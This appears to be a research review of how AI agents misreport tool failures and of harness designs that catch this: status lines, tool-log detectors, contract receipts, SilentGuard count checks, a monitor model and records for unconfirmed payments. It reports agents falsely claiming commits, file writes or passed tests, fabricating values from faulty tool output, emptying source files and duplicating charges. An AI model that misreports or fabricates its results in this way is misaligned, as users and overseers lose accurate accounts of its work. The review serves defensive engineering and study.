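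In a later complaint, *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, reported that an agent's command had emptied the files it was supposed to edit, and that the Undo button then did nothing and showed no error. The user asked for the tool to read each file completely before opening it for writing, and to stop if many files suddenly shrank. Someone who replied on the forum couldn't reproduce the problem, so this is weaker evidence than Gupta's case.

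False reports of finished work seem to be a more common complaint. Evdokimova (2026), in *“Commit created” — but it isn’t*, searched public bug reports about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, and a forum discussion about Gemini. The three most frequent false claims were that the agent had committed its changes (saved them in the project's version history), written a file, or passed the tests. Evdokimova is a product manager at Explyt, which sells a coding agent and promotes its record of agents' actions. The search gives no failure rate because nobody knows how many correct reports went unmentioned.

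Evdokimova's advice applies whatever that rate is. When an agent pastes a check's result into its report, the model wrote that text too, so Evdokimova reruns the command or reads the tool's original output, and looks for a commit in the version history.

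## Experiments: warnings, failure flags and withheld results

Several research groups have tested ways to stop an agent from passing on a wrong tool result. The simplest only change the agent's instructions. Others add software that checks each result and then either warns the agent or withholds the data. Guards for repeated actions, such as the wrapper that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested, check whether an action took effect, not whether a tool's data is correct.

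### Telling the agent to check

Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking agents to briefly check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The line made no measurable difference. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 in this test treated 60.6% of wrong values as a problem without the line and 59.6% with it.

Dip and colleagues had a similar result with simulated services that returned wrong counts. They cautioned agents in the prompt that a service can ignore part of a request, and allowed them to say they couldn't determine a count. Wrong answers fell only from 74.0% to 73.3%. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, an instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, with most of the reduction in cases with explicit errors. With partial data, the fabrication rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it.

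Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, had more success. They tested 14 models with a web search, a code executor and a second language model that summarised documents, and altered the part of each tool's reply that mattered for the answer. When the search results contained a plausible wrong answer, agents repeated it in 68.0% of cases. Instructions to verify results reduced such errors with all three tools, and agents stayed nearly as accurate when the tools worked. Labelling search results as unreliable also helped somewhat.

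These results probably differ because the agents had different means of checking the tool's output. Yang and colleagues' search and code tasks involved general knowledge and arithmetic, so a model could often work out the answer without the tool. The records in Dip and colleagues' tests were invented, and a wrong count looked just like a right one, so reading the output more carefully wouldn't have helped.

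Even an agent that notices a problem may not act on it. Yang and colleagues found cases where a model's reasoning questioned a tool's result and even stated the correct value, but the model still gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

### A required status line

Sethi and colleagues gave the agent an explicit way to report a failure. Their instruction requires one line before the answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". It also lists what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text.

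On the same 688 questions as before, dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or from 97 answers to 6. Two other prompts told the model to verify the result but didn't name a failure status, and they left 4.51% and 6.54% of answers dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that agents need a named alternative to answering. The status line also worked with the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, though less well:

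| Framework | Dishonest answers without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (half of the subject areas) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

Software can read the status line without interpreting the rest of the answer. More than 99% of the answers marked FAILED were honest, while nearly half of those without the line were fabrications. A harness should therefore treat a missing line as a failure. Some answers correctly reported FAILED but then gave a false reason, so the line doesn't guarantee that the explanation below it is true.

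Every tool reply in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. The test therefore can't show how often the instruction makes agents reject good data. The listed failures also closely match the ones in the test. An agent that receives half the rows of a file and doesn't notice would presumably write OK.

### Flags from the tool log

A harness can also flag a suspicious run without relying on anything the agent writes. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a service at the chip maker Infineon that extracts values from component datasheets. While testing models for it, they found one that gave correct values but invented the source text, without opening the datasheet. A setting that forced answers into a fixed format had disabled its tool calls. A test that checked only the values would have passed this model.

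Ye and Lin's detector applies two rules to the log of tool calls. It flags a run if the agent never opened any part of the datasheet, or opened part of it but never used the text search or table tool to check the value. The detector raised no false alarms on 207 normal runs. It also caught all 50 faults that the researchers planted, but they had made these by removing exactly the calls that the rules test for. Nobody has measured how well it catches agents that call the right tools and still answer wrongly. Ye and Lin recommend sending flagged runs to a person instead of blocking them automatically.

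### Receipts that suggest another tool

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, check the content of each result. Their software first studies tool calls from runs without faults and looks for properties that held every time. It calls these properties contracts. Examples include:

- **Type:** a temperature is always a whole number.
- **Sign:** a price is always above zero, in at least three samples.
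- **Echo:** the flight number in the reply always matches the one in the request.
- **Category:** a currency field always contains one of a few known values.
- **Relation:** two numbers always fit the same linear formula, in at least four samples.

When a later result breaks a contract, the harness passes it on with a note called a receipt. The receipt identifies the property that failed and lists tools that could redo the step. For example, if a weather tool returns text where the temperature should be a number, the receipt might suggest retrying the tool or using another weather service. The agent can ignore the receipt.

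Panthi and Abdelfattah tested receipts on 80 difficult workflows with silent faults from Zhu and colleagues' ToolMaze benchmark. Across four models, agents completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without receipts and 90 (28.1%) with them. In 62 matched pairs of runs, the agent succeeded only with receipts, and in 7 it succeeded only without them. A fifth model, tested separately, completed 5 workflows without receipts and 20 with them.

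Most of the gain seems to come from the list of alternative tools. In a follow-up, the researchers attached a general warning to every tool result, including the correct ones. Agents completed 29 of 114 runs without the warning, 30 with it, and 43 when it also listed alternative tools. In another test, agents completed 40 runs with a receipt that gave a specific diagnosis and the same list, compared with 43 with the general warning and list. These tests were too small to detect differences below about 18 percentage points, so a diagnosis might still help a little.

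Panthi and Abdelfattah argue for leaving the decision to the agent because the detector can be wrong. In one audit, it flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of normal results. Because a run contains many results, 14 of 114 fault-free runs received at least one false alarm. The receipts turned five of the 114 runs from failures into successes and five from successes into failures. A false alarm can therefore do harm even when the agent is free to ignore it.

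Whether receipts help overall depends on how common faults are. At the pessimistic end of each confidence interval, receipts produce a gain of 11.25 points in runs with a fault and a loss of 5.26 points in runs without one. They would then break even when about 32% of runs contain a fault, because 0.32 × 11.25 and 0.68 × 5.26 are both about 3.6. Few firms would accept a fault rate that high. On the central estimates, receipts do no net harm at any fault rate.

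Receipts added 7% to the cost of the agent's model calls and raised completion by 15 points. A reviewer model that checked each call before it ran added 498% to the cost and raised completion by 3.75 points.

### Checking a count without knowing the answer

SilentGuard, by Dip and colleagues, can catch wrong counts that look completely normal. It relies on the fact that every record either meets a condition or doesn't. For any conditions A and B, a service that filters correctly must therefore satisfy this identity:

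N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Here N is the number of matching records. Suppose a firm has 30 unpaid invoices, of which 12 belong to a customer named Lee. An agent asks how many unpaid invoices Lee has, and the harness sends two more queries to test the answer:

| What the service does | Unpaid, Lee | Unpaid, not Lee | Sum | All unpaid | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 12 | 18 | 30 | 30 | Passes |
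| Ignores the customer filter | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | Fails |
| Adds one to every count | 13 | 19 | 32 | 31 | Fails |
| Ignores the word "not" | 12 | 12 | 24 | 30 | Fails, but 12 is correct |
| Counts "Leeds" as "Lee" | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 | Passes, but 15 is wrong |

The fourth row shows that the check can fail even when the agent's count is correct, because the fault may affect only the harness's own queries. Missing data can also make a correct count fail the check. If two unpaid invoices have no customer recorded, many databases leave them out of both groups, so the sum is 28 instead of 30.

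The harness repeats the test for each condition in a query, since a service might ignore any of them. That takes two extra queries per condition.

If the check fails, the harness runs the request again. If the check fails a second time, the harness removes the count from the reply and tells the agent that the count is unverified. The agent can try another query, but the harness accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two answers, the harness reports that the count can't be determined.

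### Warning or withholding

Dip and colleagues used seven open-weight models to compare withholding results with other responses to a failed check. In each task, the model had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The service had one of six faults, which affected every call, so retrying didn't help.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when no fault |
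|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning that names recovery tools | 37.2% | 9.8% | 52.9% | 82.5% |
| Warning, with permission not to answer | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The first three results columns cover runs with a fault. Some answers were correct even without a check because the fault didn't always change the count.

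Allowing the agent not to answer made a large difference when it also had evidence that the count was wrong. The caution prompt gave the same permission without the evidence and had almost no effect. With both permission and evidence, the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With SilentGuard, no model gave wrong answers in more than 4% of runs.

A further test varied the evidence and the power to block separately. A language model judged each count, either with or without the results of the extra queries. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or an instruction to the harness to withhold the count. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

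| What the judge saw | Verdict was advice | Harness blocked the count |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request and reply | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The extra queries as well | 71.2% | 6.1% |

The judge with the extra evidence flagged most of the faulty runs, but agents still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. Without the evidence, the judge couldn't identify which counts to block.

A plain warning reduced wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 62.3% to 53.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. The warning also lowered the three models' average accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%. With SilentGuard, each model gave wrong answers in at most 1.4% of runs, and their fault-free accuracy was 98.1%. Company policy prevents Dip and colleagues from releasing the logs of these runs, so other researchers can't check them.

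In the earlier test on real research databases, where the documentation gave a slightly wrong filter name, most of the improvement came from a simpler check: the harness rejected any filter name that wasn't on the database's published list. This check alone reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the agent got an explicit error and could correct its request. The check can't catch a wrong value under a valid name. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for the wildlife database iNaturalist, every answer was still wrong.

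### A second model with code checks

The Monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* is a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that supervises the agent. Once an error has appeared in a run, it reviews each step and may tell the agent to change course, for example to stop repeating a call that can't succeed. Four checks then apply to the final answer:

1. Software extracts the main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result.
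2. If the answer contains no value to check, the software asks the agent to restate it.
3. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, the software recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the first check can reject a correct total.
4. If the answer has passed the other checks, a language model decides whether it addresses the question.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once. Across the same 2,100 runs with faults, the Monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%.

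An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. The software checks avoid much of this guesswork. The weaker agents may also have benefited from a stronger model's advice, since the two Llama models had the largest gains in correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often with the Monitor, but its correct answers fell by 5.7 points. The study didn't test Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, so we can't tell whether using the stronger model directly would have worked better.

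The Monitor also needs many extra model calls, an average of 6.4 for a run in which the agent takes about 11 steps. It helps least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In more than two-thirds of those runs the Monitor never acted, because a shortened file produces no error to trigger it. The recalculation can't catch the problem either. In the earlier revenue example, the software would add up the same half of the rows and get the same wrong total.

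### Why warnings worked in one study but not another

Panthi and Abdelfattah's warnings more than doubled the number of completed tasks, while Dip and colleagues' plain warning left 70.1% of answers wrong, but the two studies measured different things. In ToolMaze, which Panthi and Abdelfattah used, an agent completes a task by finding a way around the fault. The task counts as incomplete whether the agent honestly reports the failure or invents an answer, so the completion rate doesn't show how many false answers their warnings prevented.

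Dip and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if its number was wrong, even if the agent added a caveat. After a plain warning, 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. This would give a person reading the answer some reason to doubt the number, but software that extracted only the number would miss the warning.

The faults were different too. Many ToolMaze faults break a visible pattern, for example by returning a price below zero. When Dip and colleagues tried Outcome Monitors on their own tasks, its contracts flagged only 3.5% of the faulty runs, and 72.2% of answers were wrong. Because the agents received so few warnings, this result is weak evidence about whether receipts work.

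The biggest difference between the main ToolMaze tests and the counting tasks was probably what the agent could do next. In the main ToolMaze tests, 91.5% of receipts left the agent with at least two ways to recover, and half of the faults affected only a tool's first call. In the counting tasks, the fault affected every call. Naming recovery tools there reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 37.2%, but agents mostly switched to giving no count instead of finding the correct one.

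This may also explain why the status line worked. An agent with a FAILED status, another tool or permission not to answer can do something other than report the number. A plain warning marks the number as doubtful, but the task still requires a number and the agent has no other. This explanation fits the experiments, but nobody has tested the status line and a list of tools on the same tasks.

Whether retries work also depends on whether the fault persists. When a ToolMaze fault affected only the first call, sending every call twice completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. On the counting tasks, the same policy left 74.4% of answers wrong. It is also dangerous for tools that take actions. In ToolMaze, it repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run.

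### Wrong answers and unanswered tasks

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. If a quarter of 1,000 counting tasks had one of the six faults, then based on the study's figures, unguarded agents would give about 678 correct answers and 221 wrong ones, while agents with SilentGuard would give about 643 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. SilentGuard would prevent about 200 wrong answers and lose about 35 correct ones, but about a third of the tasks would go unanswered and have to be completed another way.

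Whether SilentGuard is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Dip and colleagues score each method by its share of correct answers minus λ times its share of wrong ones, where λ is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. For the six original faults, SilentGuard gives 14.0 percentage points fewer correct answers and 72.3 points fewer wrong ones, so it scores better if λ is above 14.0 ÷ 72.3, or about 0.2.

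| Tasks with faults | Correct, unguarded | Correct, SilentGuard | Wrong, unguarded | Wrong, SilentGuard | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, original faults | 16.4% | 2.4% | 74.0% | 1.7% | 0.2 |
| Counts, new faults | 38.9% | 19.0% | 61.1% | 24.5% | 0.5 |
| Lists, original faults | 43.7% | 21.1% | 49.3% | 9.1% | 0.6 |
| Lists, new faults | 56.7% | 7.1% | 37.8% | 11.5% | 1.9 |

The researchers wrote the new faults after they finished designing SilentGuard, so those rows better indicate how it would handle unfamiliar problems. For lists with new faults, withholding is worthwhile only if a wrong list does nearly twice as much harm as a correct list does good. That might well be true for a firm deciding which customers to charge, but probably not for someone looking for reading suggestions.

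Dip and colleagues also tried having the harness repair the count by calculating it another way. On the original faults, this gave 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones. But on 216 tasks with new faults, it returned 102 wrong counts and marked 49 of them as verified, so a user would have had no reason to doubt those 49.

The checks also take time. With SilentGuard, a run with a fault took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as many tokens. SilentGuard makes no extra model calls, but it sent an average of 5.2 extra queries for each filtered count. Stopping at the first failed check would reduce that to 2.3 on faulty results and still catch every fault that the full check caught. Even that many would be a problem with services that charge for each query or limit the number of queries.

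SilentGuard withholds data only when an exact check fails, such as the count identity. If a result breaks a pattern learned from earlier runs, SilentGuard only warns the agent, because the pattern may not always hold. This division is sensible, but the evidence for warning about broken patterns rather than withholding the data is weak. In a small ToolMaze test, agents completed 33.5% of tasks with warnings and 32.1% with the data withheld.

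### Faults that pass every check

Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested their detector on faults based on the real failures described in *When Errors Become Narratives*. Someone who hadn't seen the contracts designed these faults, and the detector caught about 46% of them. With one of the models, it caught 25 of 30 faults that changed a structured value but only 6 of 27 that corrupted plausible text. It caught none of the truncated results.

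Receipts didn't improve task completion in this test, partly because agents already completed about two-thirds of the tasks. In the unguarded runs where the researchers could trace a corrupted value, the value reached a later tool call or the final answer about a fifth of the time. Most of those runs still counted as successes, so the completion rate didn't reflect some of the damage.

More checking can't solve this if all the evidence comes from the same faulty source. Dip and colleagues simulated a service that inflated every filtered count and adjusted its other answers to keep the identity true. Even the full check caught only 2.8% of the wrong counts. To find the rest, the harness would need to compare the counts with a separate source, such as the firm's own invoice records.

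## Design proposals: how to report an action that has not been confirmed

When a charge times out, most software can record it only as a success or an error. An agent that reads "error" may charge the customer again, and a manager who reads "success" has no reason to check whether the charge went through. A better design would add a third label for actions the harness sent but nobody has confirmed, and would keep that label from the tool through to the final report.

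### What current protocols can express

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool result carries a true-or-false error flag. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), counts a failure in the service behind the tool as an execution error, which "language models can use to self-correct and retry". Retrying is a good response to a date in the wrong format, but if the failed call was a charge that may have gone through, retrying could charge the customer twice.

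A tool's developer can partly work around this. MCP lets a tool declare a schema for its output, so a charging tool could return a "state" field whose possible values include "unknown". But the field wouldn't be part of the protocol, so another firm's harness would have no rule for handling it and would just pass it to the model.

MCP also has an annotation, `idempotentHint`, for tools that are safe to repeat. It is false by default, and a blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project stresses that every annotation is only a hint. The annotation doesn't supply an idempotency key, so the caller can't use it to make an unsafe tool safe to repeat. The message's identifier can't serve as the key either, because the specification requires a new identifier when a harness resends a request with extra input that the server asked for.

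The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an extension called Tasks for slow operations. The server saves a task, returns its ID and continues working, and the caller uses the ID to check the status, even after a restart. The draft of the extension lists five statuses: working, input required, completed, cancelled and failed. "Working" is close to "sent, not confirmed", but if the server loses contact with the payment service, it has to leave the task at "working" or give it a final status that may be false.

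The status names can also mislead. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a task counts as "completed" even if the tool's result has its error flag set. "Failed" covers only protocol errors, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for C# developers. A manager who watched only for failed tasks would therefore miss a declined card. A task may also still finish after the server acknowledges a request to cancel it.

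The biggest gap is at the start of a task. TinyFish, discussing an earlier experimental version, points out that the caller learns the task's ID only from the first reply. If that reply is lost, the caller can't ask about the task, and resending the request may create a duplicate. The server still issues the ID in its reply in the current version, so the problem seems to remain. The server also decides whether to create a task for each request, so the caller can't require one.

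HTTP, the protocol underneath web services, has long had a code for unfinished work. Status 202, "Accepted", means that the server has taken the request but hasn't finished processing it, and may never act on it. HTTP can't send the final result later, so a well-designed service includes a link where the caller can check. But a tool that treats every code from 200 to 299 as success will report an accepted request as completed.

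Version 0.3 of the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for handing tasks from one agent to another, separates "submitted" from "working" and includes "unknown" for a task whose state nobody can determine. These states describe the whole task, not each action within it. If the agent doing the task charges a card, loses the reply and treats the charge as successful, it can still mark the task as completed.

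| Format | Accepted but not finished | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|
| MCP notification | No reply of any kind | No reply of any kind |
| MCP tool result | Only in the tool's own text or fields | Only in the tool's own text or fields |
| MCP task | "Working" | No status |
| HTTP | 202 "Accepted" | No dedicated code |
| Agent2Agent 0.3 | "Submitted" or "working" | "Unknown", for the whole task |

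### In-doubt transactions and receipts

Databases have a formal state for a transaction whose outcome is unknown. When a change involves several databases, they can use two-phase commit. A coordinator first asks each database to prepare. A database that agrees saves the change and can no longer cancel it on its own. The coordinator then sends the decision to commit or cancel. If a prepared database loses contact with the coordinator before the decision arrives, its transaction is "in doubt". The database records the transaction in a list that survives a restart, and keeps the affected records locked until the coordinator returns or an administrator resolves the transaction manually.

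Agents can't rely on this method for most outside actions. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web services and mail servers don't support it. *SagaLLM* (2025), a design for teams of agents, avoids it partly because agents could get stuck during the uncertain period. A harness can still keep a durable list of in-doubt actions without locking anything.

The design by He and Yu for agents that write to databases includes such a state, called OUTCOME UNKNOWN. The database saves a receipt in the same transaction as the change, so either both exist or neither does. Until the receipt arrives, the agent's belief that it has completed an action, such as placing an order, remains tentative. If the response gets lost, the belief moves to OUTCOME UNKNOWN, and the client uses the same identifier to retry the request or ask for the receipt. The system permanently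 ties each identifier to the exact content of the request, so a retry with a different amount gets an error.

In He and Yu's design, a timeout never counts as proof of failure. If an outside service has reserved an approval for an order, it must keep the approval reserved until it has proof that the order can no longer go through, even if that means holding it forever. They accept this indefinite wait because releasing the approval too early could let two conflicting orders through.

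Tests of a prototype covered 28 scenarios, each run 100 times. After a lost response, a retry returned the original receipt without repeating the change. When the database cancelled a change, the agent's tentative belief never became active. The design added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit, far less than the time a model takes to respond.

These tests used simulated agents, so they don't show what a language model would tell a user while the outcome was unknown. One reported result also contradicts the paper's reasoning. The theory section correctly explains that an order of 60 units would break a cap of 80 when current exposure is 45, since the total would be 105, but the results list approving that order as correct. This error concerns limit checks, not lost responses, but it casts doubt on the claim that the prototype handled all 28 scenarios as specified.

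The receipt also covers only the firm's own database. For the $40 charge, the payment service would have to provide an equivalent, such as a charge record that the harness can look up by key.

### Holding an action until the task is settled

A harness can avoid some uncertainty by delaying actions that it can't undo. Mohammadi and colleagues' Atomix treats a group of related calls as one transaction. Suppose an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car, then emails a confirmation. The bookings go ahead immediately because they can be cancelled. Atomix holds the email back and gives the agent a "queued" acknowledgement. If a booking fails, Atomix cancels the others and discards the email.

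When Atomix abandons a transaction, it labels the outcome. An abandoned effect is "clean" if Atomix undid it, "leaked" if something irreversible had already gone out, and "unresolved" if, for example, a cancellation failed. A "partial commit" means one irreversible action went out and a later one failed. Atomix reports every label except "clean" to the operator. These labels are more useful than a single "failed" label because each case needs a different response.

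In a test with 500 emails that the harness should have stopped, Atomix let none out. Without transactions, all 500 went out, and with a system that only undoes actions afterwards, 400 did. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that it was supposed to send. The protection depends on the developer classifying each tool correctly. When the email tool was deliberately misclassified, 300 of the 500 emails that should have been stopped got out.

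In a separate test on retail tasks, where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, agents with Atomix finished 57% of tasks without duplicates or leftover changes. Most of the alternatives scored 0% to 7%, but a simpler method that restored a saved checkpoint and replayed the calls scored 53%. With only 30 tasks per method, the difference between that method and Atomix could be due to chance.

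An agent that reads "queued" may tell the user "I've emailed the confirmation", but Atomix may later discard the email. The agent should therefore wait for the transaction to settle before giving its final report, or describe the email as queued. Even after Atomix releases the email, the agent may not know whether it was sent, because the mail server's reply can get lost.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stores each outgoing action in an outbox with an idempotency key and a release status. After a crash, it resends an action it had already dispatched only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it marks the action for audit or compensation. If the crash interrupted a transaction while it was executing and only some receipts exist, a person has to review the transaction.

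These rules for unknown outcomes are sensible, but the paper's main test doesn't measure how well they work. The test covered policy violations, such as sending out a secret or deleting too many files, not lost replies. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows, while approaches based on existing defences stopped 14.

### Undoing an action that may not have happened

Another approach is to let actions take effect and reverse them if the task fails. *SagaLLM* pairs every step with a compensating step, such as a cancellation for a booking. If the third step fails, the system compensates for the second and then the first. This works well when the system knows which steps took effect.

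Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built a version that developers can add to existing agents. Its log has four states: pending, completed, failed and compensated. It has no state for an unknown outcome. If the $40 charge timed out and the request had no idempotency key, the published procedure could make things worse:

1. The harness logs the charge as pending and sends it.
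2. The call times out. The harness treats this as an error and changes the state to failed.
3. If the error looks temporary, the harness retries. If the first charge went through, the customer pays $80.
4. If the retries also fail, a language model looks for an alternative tool. It might choose a second payment provider and charge the customer again.
5. If that fails too, the harness reverses the earlier steps. A refund would normally need the charge number from the tool's result, but a call that timed out returned no result.

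RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if RAC can't find a way to reverse them. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption that may need more work. It is wrong for email, which is risky to send precisely because it can't be recalled.

The researchers found that, on complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in both time and tokens than recovery planned by a language model, which is a good reason to reverse known effects with fixed code. When an action's effect is unknown, the harness should first check whether there is anything to reverse.

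### Who should list the uncertain actions

Li proposes three additions to protocols such as MCP:

- a standard idempotency-key argument for every tool that is unsafe to repeat
- a declared read-back operation for every write
- published limits on how long a request can stay in transit and how long its effect can take to appear

Without the time limits, an empty read-back isn't evidence that nothing happened. Only the service's operator can provide these three things, so a protocol could require a place for them but couldn't make an old payment system support them.

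Li's sandbox also had a form for the agent's final report. The agent had to choose "completed", "partial" or "failed", write a short summary and list any operations whose outcome was uncertain. In most runs with a duplicate, agents chose "completed" and left the list empty. So a field for uncertainty is not enough if the model has to fill it in.

The harness could fill it in instead of the model. It can detect which writes ended in a timeout or a server error and add them to the report regardless of the model's output. In Li's main experiment, this would have put a warning on roughly half of the duplicates. Most of the others came from redelivery, which produces no timeout or server error for the harness to list.

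### A status record for the $40 charge

These designs can be combined into one status record for each action. The record takes the key and release status from Cordon, the unknown state from He and Yu, the read-back and time limits from Li, and the operator's role from Atomix. None of the papers tested the whole combination.

The harness saves the record before sending anything. For this charge, the intended effect is "one charge of $40 to customer 118 for invoice 2041", and the key is "invoice-2041-payment-1". The final 1 distinguishes this payment from a second instalment on the same invoice. The harness sends the first request at 9:00:00 and adds the time of each later attempt to the record.

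| Time | Latest reply | Read-back | State | Next check | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | None | Not done | Unknown | 9:00:30 | Harness |
| 9:00:30 | Timeout | Not done | Unknown | 9:00:35, resend with the same key | Harness |
| 9:01:10 | Second timeout | No charge listed | Unknown | 9:10:00, resend with the same key | Maria Silva, accounts |
| 9:10:05 | Charge 7731 succeeded | One charge | Confirmed | None | Nobody |

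The state is unknown from the first row because the harness could crash after saving the record, and nobody could then tell whether it had sent the request. The empty list at 9:01:10 doesn't change the state to failed, since either request may still be on its way.

The user would see these messages:

- 9:00:00: "Charging $40 for invoice 2041. Not confirmed yet."
- 9:00:30: "The payment service hasn't replied, so the $40 charge may or may not have gone through. We're trying again with the same reference to avoid a second charge."
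- 9:01:10: "The $40 charge is still unconfirmed. Please don't charge the customer again or mark the invoice as paid. Maria Silva in accounts is responsible for it, and the next check is at 9:10."
- 9:10:05: "Confirmed: the customer paid $40 for invoice 2041. The charge number is 7731."

The third message is the most important, because the user learns from it what to avoid doing. The agent may well finish its other work and write its final report before 9:10, so the report should include the third message. The harness has to deliver the fourth message itself, since the agent may no longer be running.

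If the bank declines the card, the record ends in the failed state and the message is "The bank declined the card. The customer hasn't paid anything." The partial state is for batches, with a message such as "Two of the three customers have paid. The bank declined Lee's card."

If the payment service never returns a clear result, the harness has to stop resending before the key expires. Maria then checks the service's records or contacts its support staff, and enters what she finds. The state stays unknown until she does. As in He and Yu's design, it should never change to failed just because time has passed.

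If a service accepts no key, the harness shouldn't resend the charge just because the list is empty. If Maria decides to risk a second charge, that charge gets its own record. A list showing one charge can then settle only one of the two records, because the other request may still be in transit. In the earlier example where a late request made the customer pay $80, this rule would have kept a check open after the agent reported success, so the firm could have found and refunded the duplicate, though the rule wouldn't have prevented it.

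While the charge's status is unknown, the harness should also hold back any step that depends on it, such as marking the invoice as paid. The agent can continue with unrelated work. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which the system passes only validated updates to later steps.

### What to tell the agent

The agent needs a short result with a definite next step. For example, the result could read, "Outcome unknown. The customer may have paid. Don't send this charge again. Continue with steps that don't depend on it, or ask Maria Silva." The earlier experiments suggest that a warning works best when the agent has something else it can do.

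The result shouldn't include a promise that the harness will resolve the problem, because such a promise may have led one model in Li's tests to ask the operator less often.

A harness also shouldn't rely on the agent to follow the instruction. It can refuse a repeated charge that has no key and keep the original key on every retry. The instruction then mainly keeps the agent from wasting steps on calls that the harness will block.

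### Alarms and owners

If the harness keeps the records and sends the alarms, one crash can stop both. A separate program should therefore look for records whose next check is overdue. It should run on another machine and have its own way of alerting people. In Wu's personal assistant, a single filter silenced even the emergency channel.

An overdue record works like a missed heartbeat. If the harness stops at 9:02, it can't update the record at 9:10, so the separate program alerts Maria. Someone should test this by stopping the harness in a test account.

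Status records can't reveal a duplicate caused by redelivery, because the harness received a success reply and closed the record. To catch these duplicates, the separate program has to compare the payment service's list of charges with the firm's invoices and look for mismatches, such as two $40 charges for one $40 invoice. A daily comparison would usually find the duplicate before the customer did.

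Every unresolved record should have one named owner and a deputy who takes over after a deadline. The lost medical orders at the US Department of Veterans Affairs sat in a queue that at first had no named owner. Atomix and Cordon leave their hardest cases to a person, so a firm that used them would still have to name that person.

The owner also needs access to the evidence. Li's simulated operator could see what had happened and, in all but one set of tests, answered after 15 simulated minutes. A finance manager who can't log in to the payment service can only reread the agent's report. Maria needs to be able to see the charges and issue a refund.

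### Would people ignore the reports?

People may stop reading these messages if they get too many. Hospitals have had this problem, known as alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarm signals from medical devices needed no clinical response. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of which resulted in death. Alarm fatigue was the most common contributing factor, though not every event involved it.

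Agents could also produce many alarms. A task contains many calls, so even a low rate of false alarms per call adds up, as it did with Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector.

The number of unknown outcomes that reach a person depends largely on the tools. Suppose a firm's agents make 10,000 writes a day and 0.1% of them time out, leaving ten unknown outcomes. If the tools accept idempotency keys and resending settles nine of the ten within a minute, only one reaches a person. Without keys or a reliable way to check whether a write succeeded, all ten may. A firm with too many alerts should therefore first find out which tools cause them.

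Li's results give some idea of the operator's workload when agents decide for themselves whether to ask. In the tests of different recovery methods, agents without added protection used an average of 0.6 minutes of the operator's time per run. At 15 minutes per question, that is about one question every 25 runs, even though the runs contained deliberate faults. The agents needed to ask more often than that, because they also caused many duplicates without asking anyone.

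Only some of these messages should interrupt people. An action whose outcome has been unknown for ten seconds can appear on a status page without an alert. If the outcome is still unknown after the first automatic checks, the action can go on a list that its owner reads once or twice a day. An immediate alert makes sense when a large sum is at stake or another step can't wait. For the $40 charge, the list would probably be enough.

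A status record produces a message only when a specific reply is missing. The message gives the amount and the next check, and the harness withdraws it once the outcome is known. If every report instead ended with a general caution such as "please verify these results", readers would soon learn to skip it.

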